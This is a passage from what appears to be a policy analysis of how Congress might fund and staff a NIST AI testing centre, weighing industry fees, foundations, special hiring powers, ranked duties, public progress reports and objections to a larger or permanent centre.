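The simplest remedy is to set a minimum amount in the spending law. Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress did this for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, but not for the centre. There is no evidence yet that the minimum sped up the release of any document, and a higher one would take money from other NIST research, which the House's 2027 bill already cuts.

The Great American AI Act would let the centre charge fees to the auditors it licenses and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The centre could spend the fees without waiting for Congress to vote, but they could not exceed its costs. This funding would spare the other laboratories from paying for the centre.

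Drug review is the best-known precedent for funding oversight with industry fees. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has committed to target times for its decisions. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers, and decisions came faster. But Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry first, so the companies gain some influence over how their regulator works.

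The comparison with AI is imperfect. A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it benefits from a quicker review. The draft does not require a developer to get the centre's approval before releasing a model, so the developer would gain much less from a faster test. There would also be very few payers. If five developers equally shared the $84 million cost of IFP's full version of the centre, each would pay about $17 million, and losing one would remove a fifth of the income.

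Fees might also arrive late. The director would have to set them by formal rule, after public comment, and the centre's legal basis would expire after three years. Bednar found that agencies left more than a third of new rules unfinished at the end of a four-year presidential term. Until the fees arrived, the centre would need ordinary appropriations.

A foundation, a nonprofit that raises private money for an agency, would make NIST more dependent on the industry than fees would. Donors, unlike fee payers, choose how much to give and for what. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had a foundation for decades. In 2018, NIH ended a large trial of moderate drinking after finding that its officials had courted alcohol companies to fund it through the foundation. An AI company that paid for tests of its own models would create the same problem. A foundation would be safer for funding fellowships,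 prizes or shared equipment, where a donor gains little from a particular result.

### Would special pay and borrowed experts help?

The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The 2023 hiring drive showed that such powers can bring in recruits quickly, but that a new administration can lose them just as fast. The power to offer higher salaries would also be of little use if a hiring freeze covered the centre.

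Fifteen experts would cost at least $5 million a year on IFP's assumptions, a quarter of the $20 million that the bill authorizes. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit at the June committee meeting but withdrew it, accepting that nobody yet knew the right number. Without a bigger budget, a higher limit would mostly let the centre replace cheaper staff with more expensive ones. That might be the right choice, since a few people who can design a good test may be more useful than a larger team that cannot.

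Borrowing experts is cheaper, and the TRAINS task force already gives the centre access to specialists at other agencies. But for expertise in frontier models, the centre would have to rely mostly on the companies it tests. Someone on loan from a developer may be judging a future employer's product or a rival's, and will leave around the time they have learned how the government works. Borrowing therefore suits a single evaluation better than the yearly duties that are most likely to lapse.

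### Fewer tasks and public progress reports

Congress could rank the 27 duties in the Great American AI Act and let the centre drop the lower priorities when money is short. H.R. 8516 is a partial step because it makes most activities optional, but it does not rank them. NIST's 2026 decision to stop analysing every software flaw shows that an agency can narrow its work openly. Ranking the duties would cost nothing, but it would be politically difficult because each duty has a sponsor who would not want it near the bottom of the list.

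Public progress reports have the best record of any remedy here, judging by the 2023 order and the British transparency standard. All three proposals require the centre to send Congress its budget, goals and measures of success each year, but they do not require it to publish them. Publication would take little staff time. Officials may work towards whatever a report counts, so a report would be more useful if it listed which important models the centre had tested, how soon after release it had tested them, and whether anyone acted on the findings, instead of counting documents. The centre could publish this list without revealing the findings.

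### The case against a bigger or permanent centre

Some opponents of AI oversight doubt that the government should do this work at all. Trump promised on the day of the pact that he would "never stifle" the technology, and praised the companies for policing themselves. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The objection has less force against the AI Security and Innovation Act, which gives the centre no power to regulate and bars governments from regulating companies using information they give the centre. It has more force against the Great American AI Act, under which the centre would license auditors and refer developers to the attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

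Even supporters of the centre have argued against naming a large sum now. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wants more than $20 million a year but warned colleagues not to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment at the same meeting. Recruitment is another reason to start lower. By IFP's ratios, $100 million a year would pay for about 220 posts, and NIST has had trouble recruiting far fewer AI specialists than that. The Great American AI Act partly addresses this by letting the centre keep unspent money for later years.

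None of the three proposals would make the centre permanent. An expiry date gives Congress a reason to check whether the centre is useful before renewing it, which is sensible while methods for testing AI are changing fast. But the expiry date also makes recruitment harder, particularly under the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act. By the time the centre had hired its staff and written its rules for auditors, it might have little more than a year left.

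Other critics think a testing centre is too weak a remedy. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm from AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would also override some state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, even if Congress fully funded the centre, developers could still ignore its findings.
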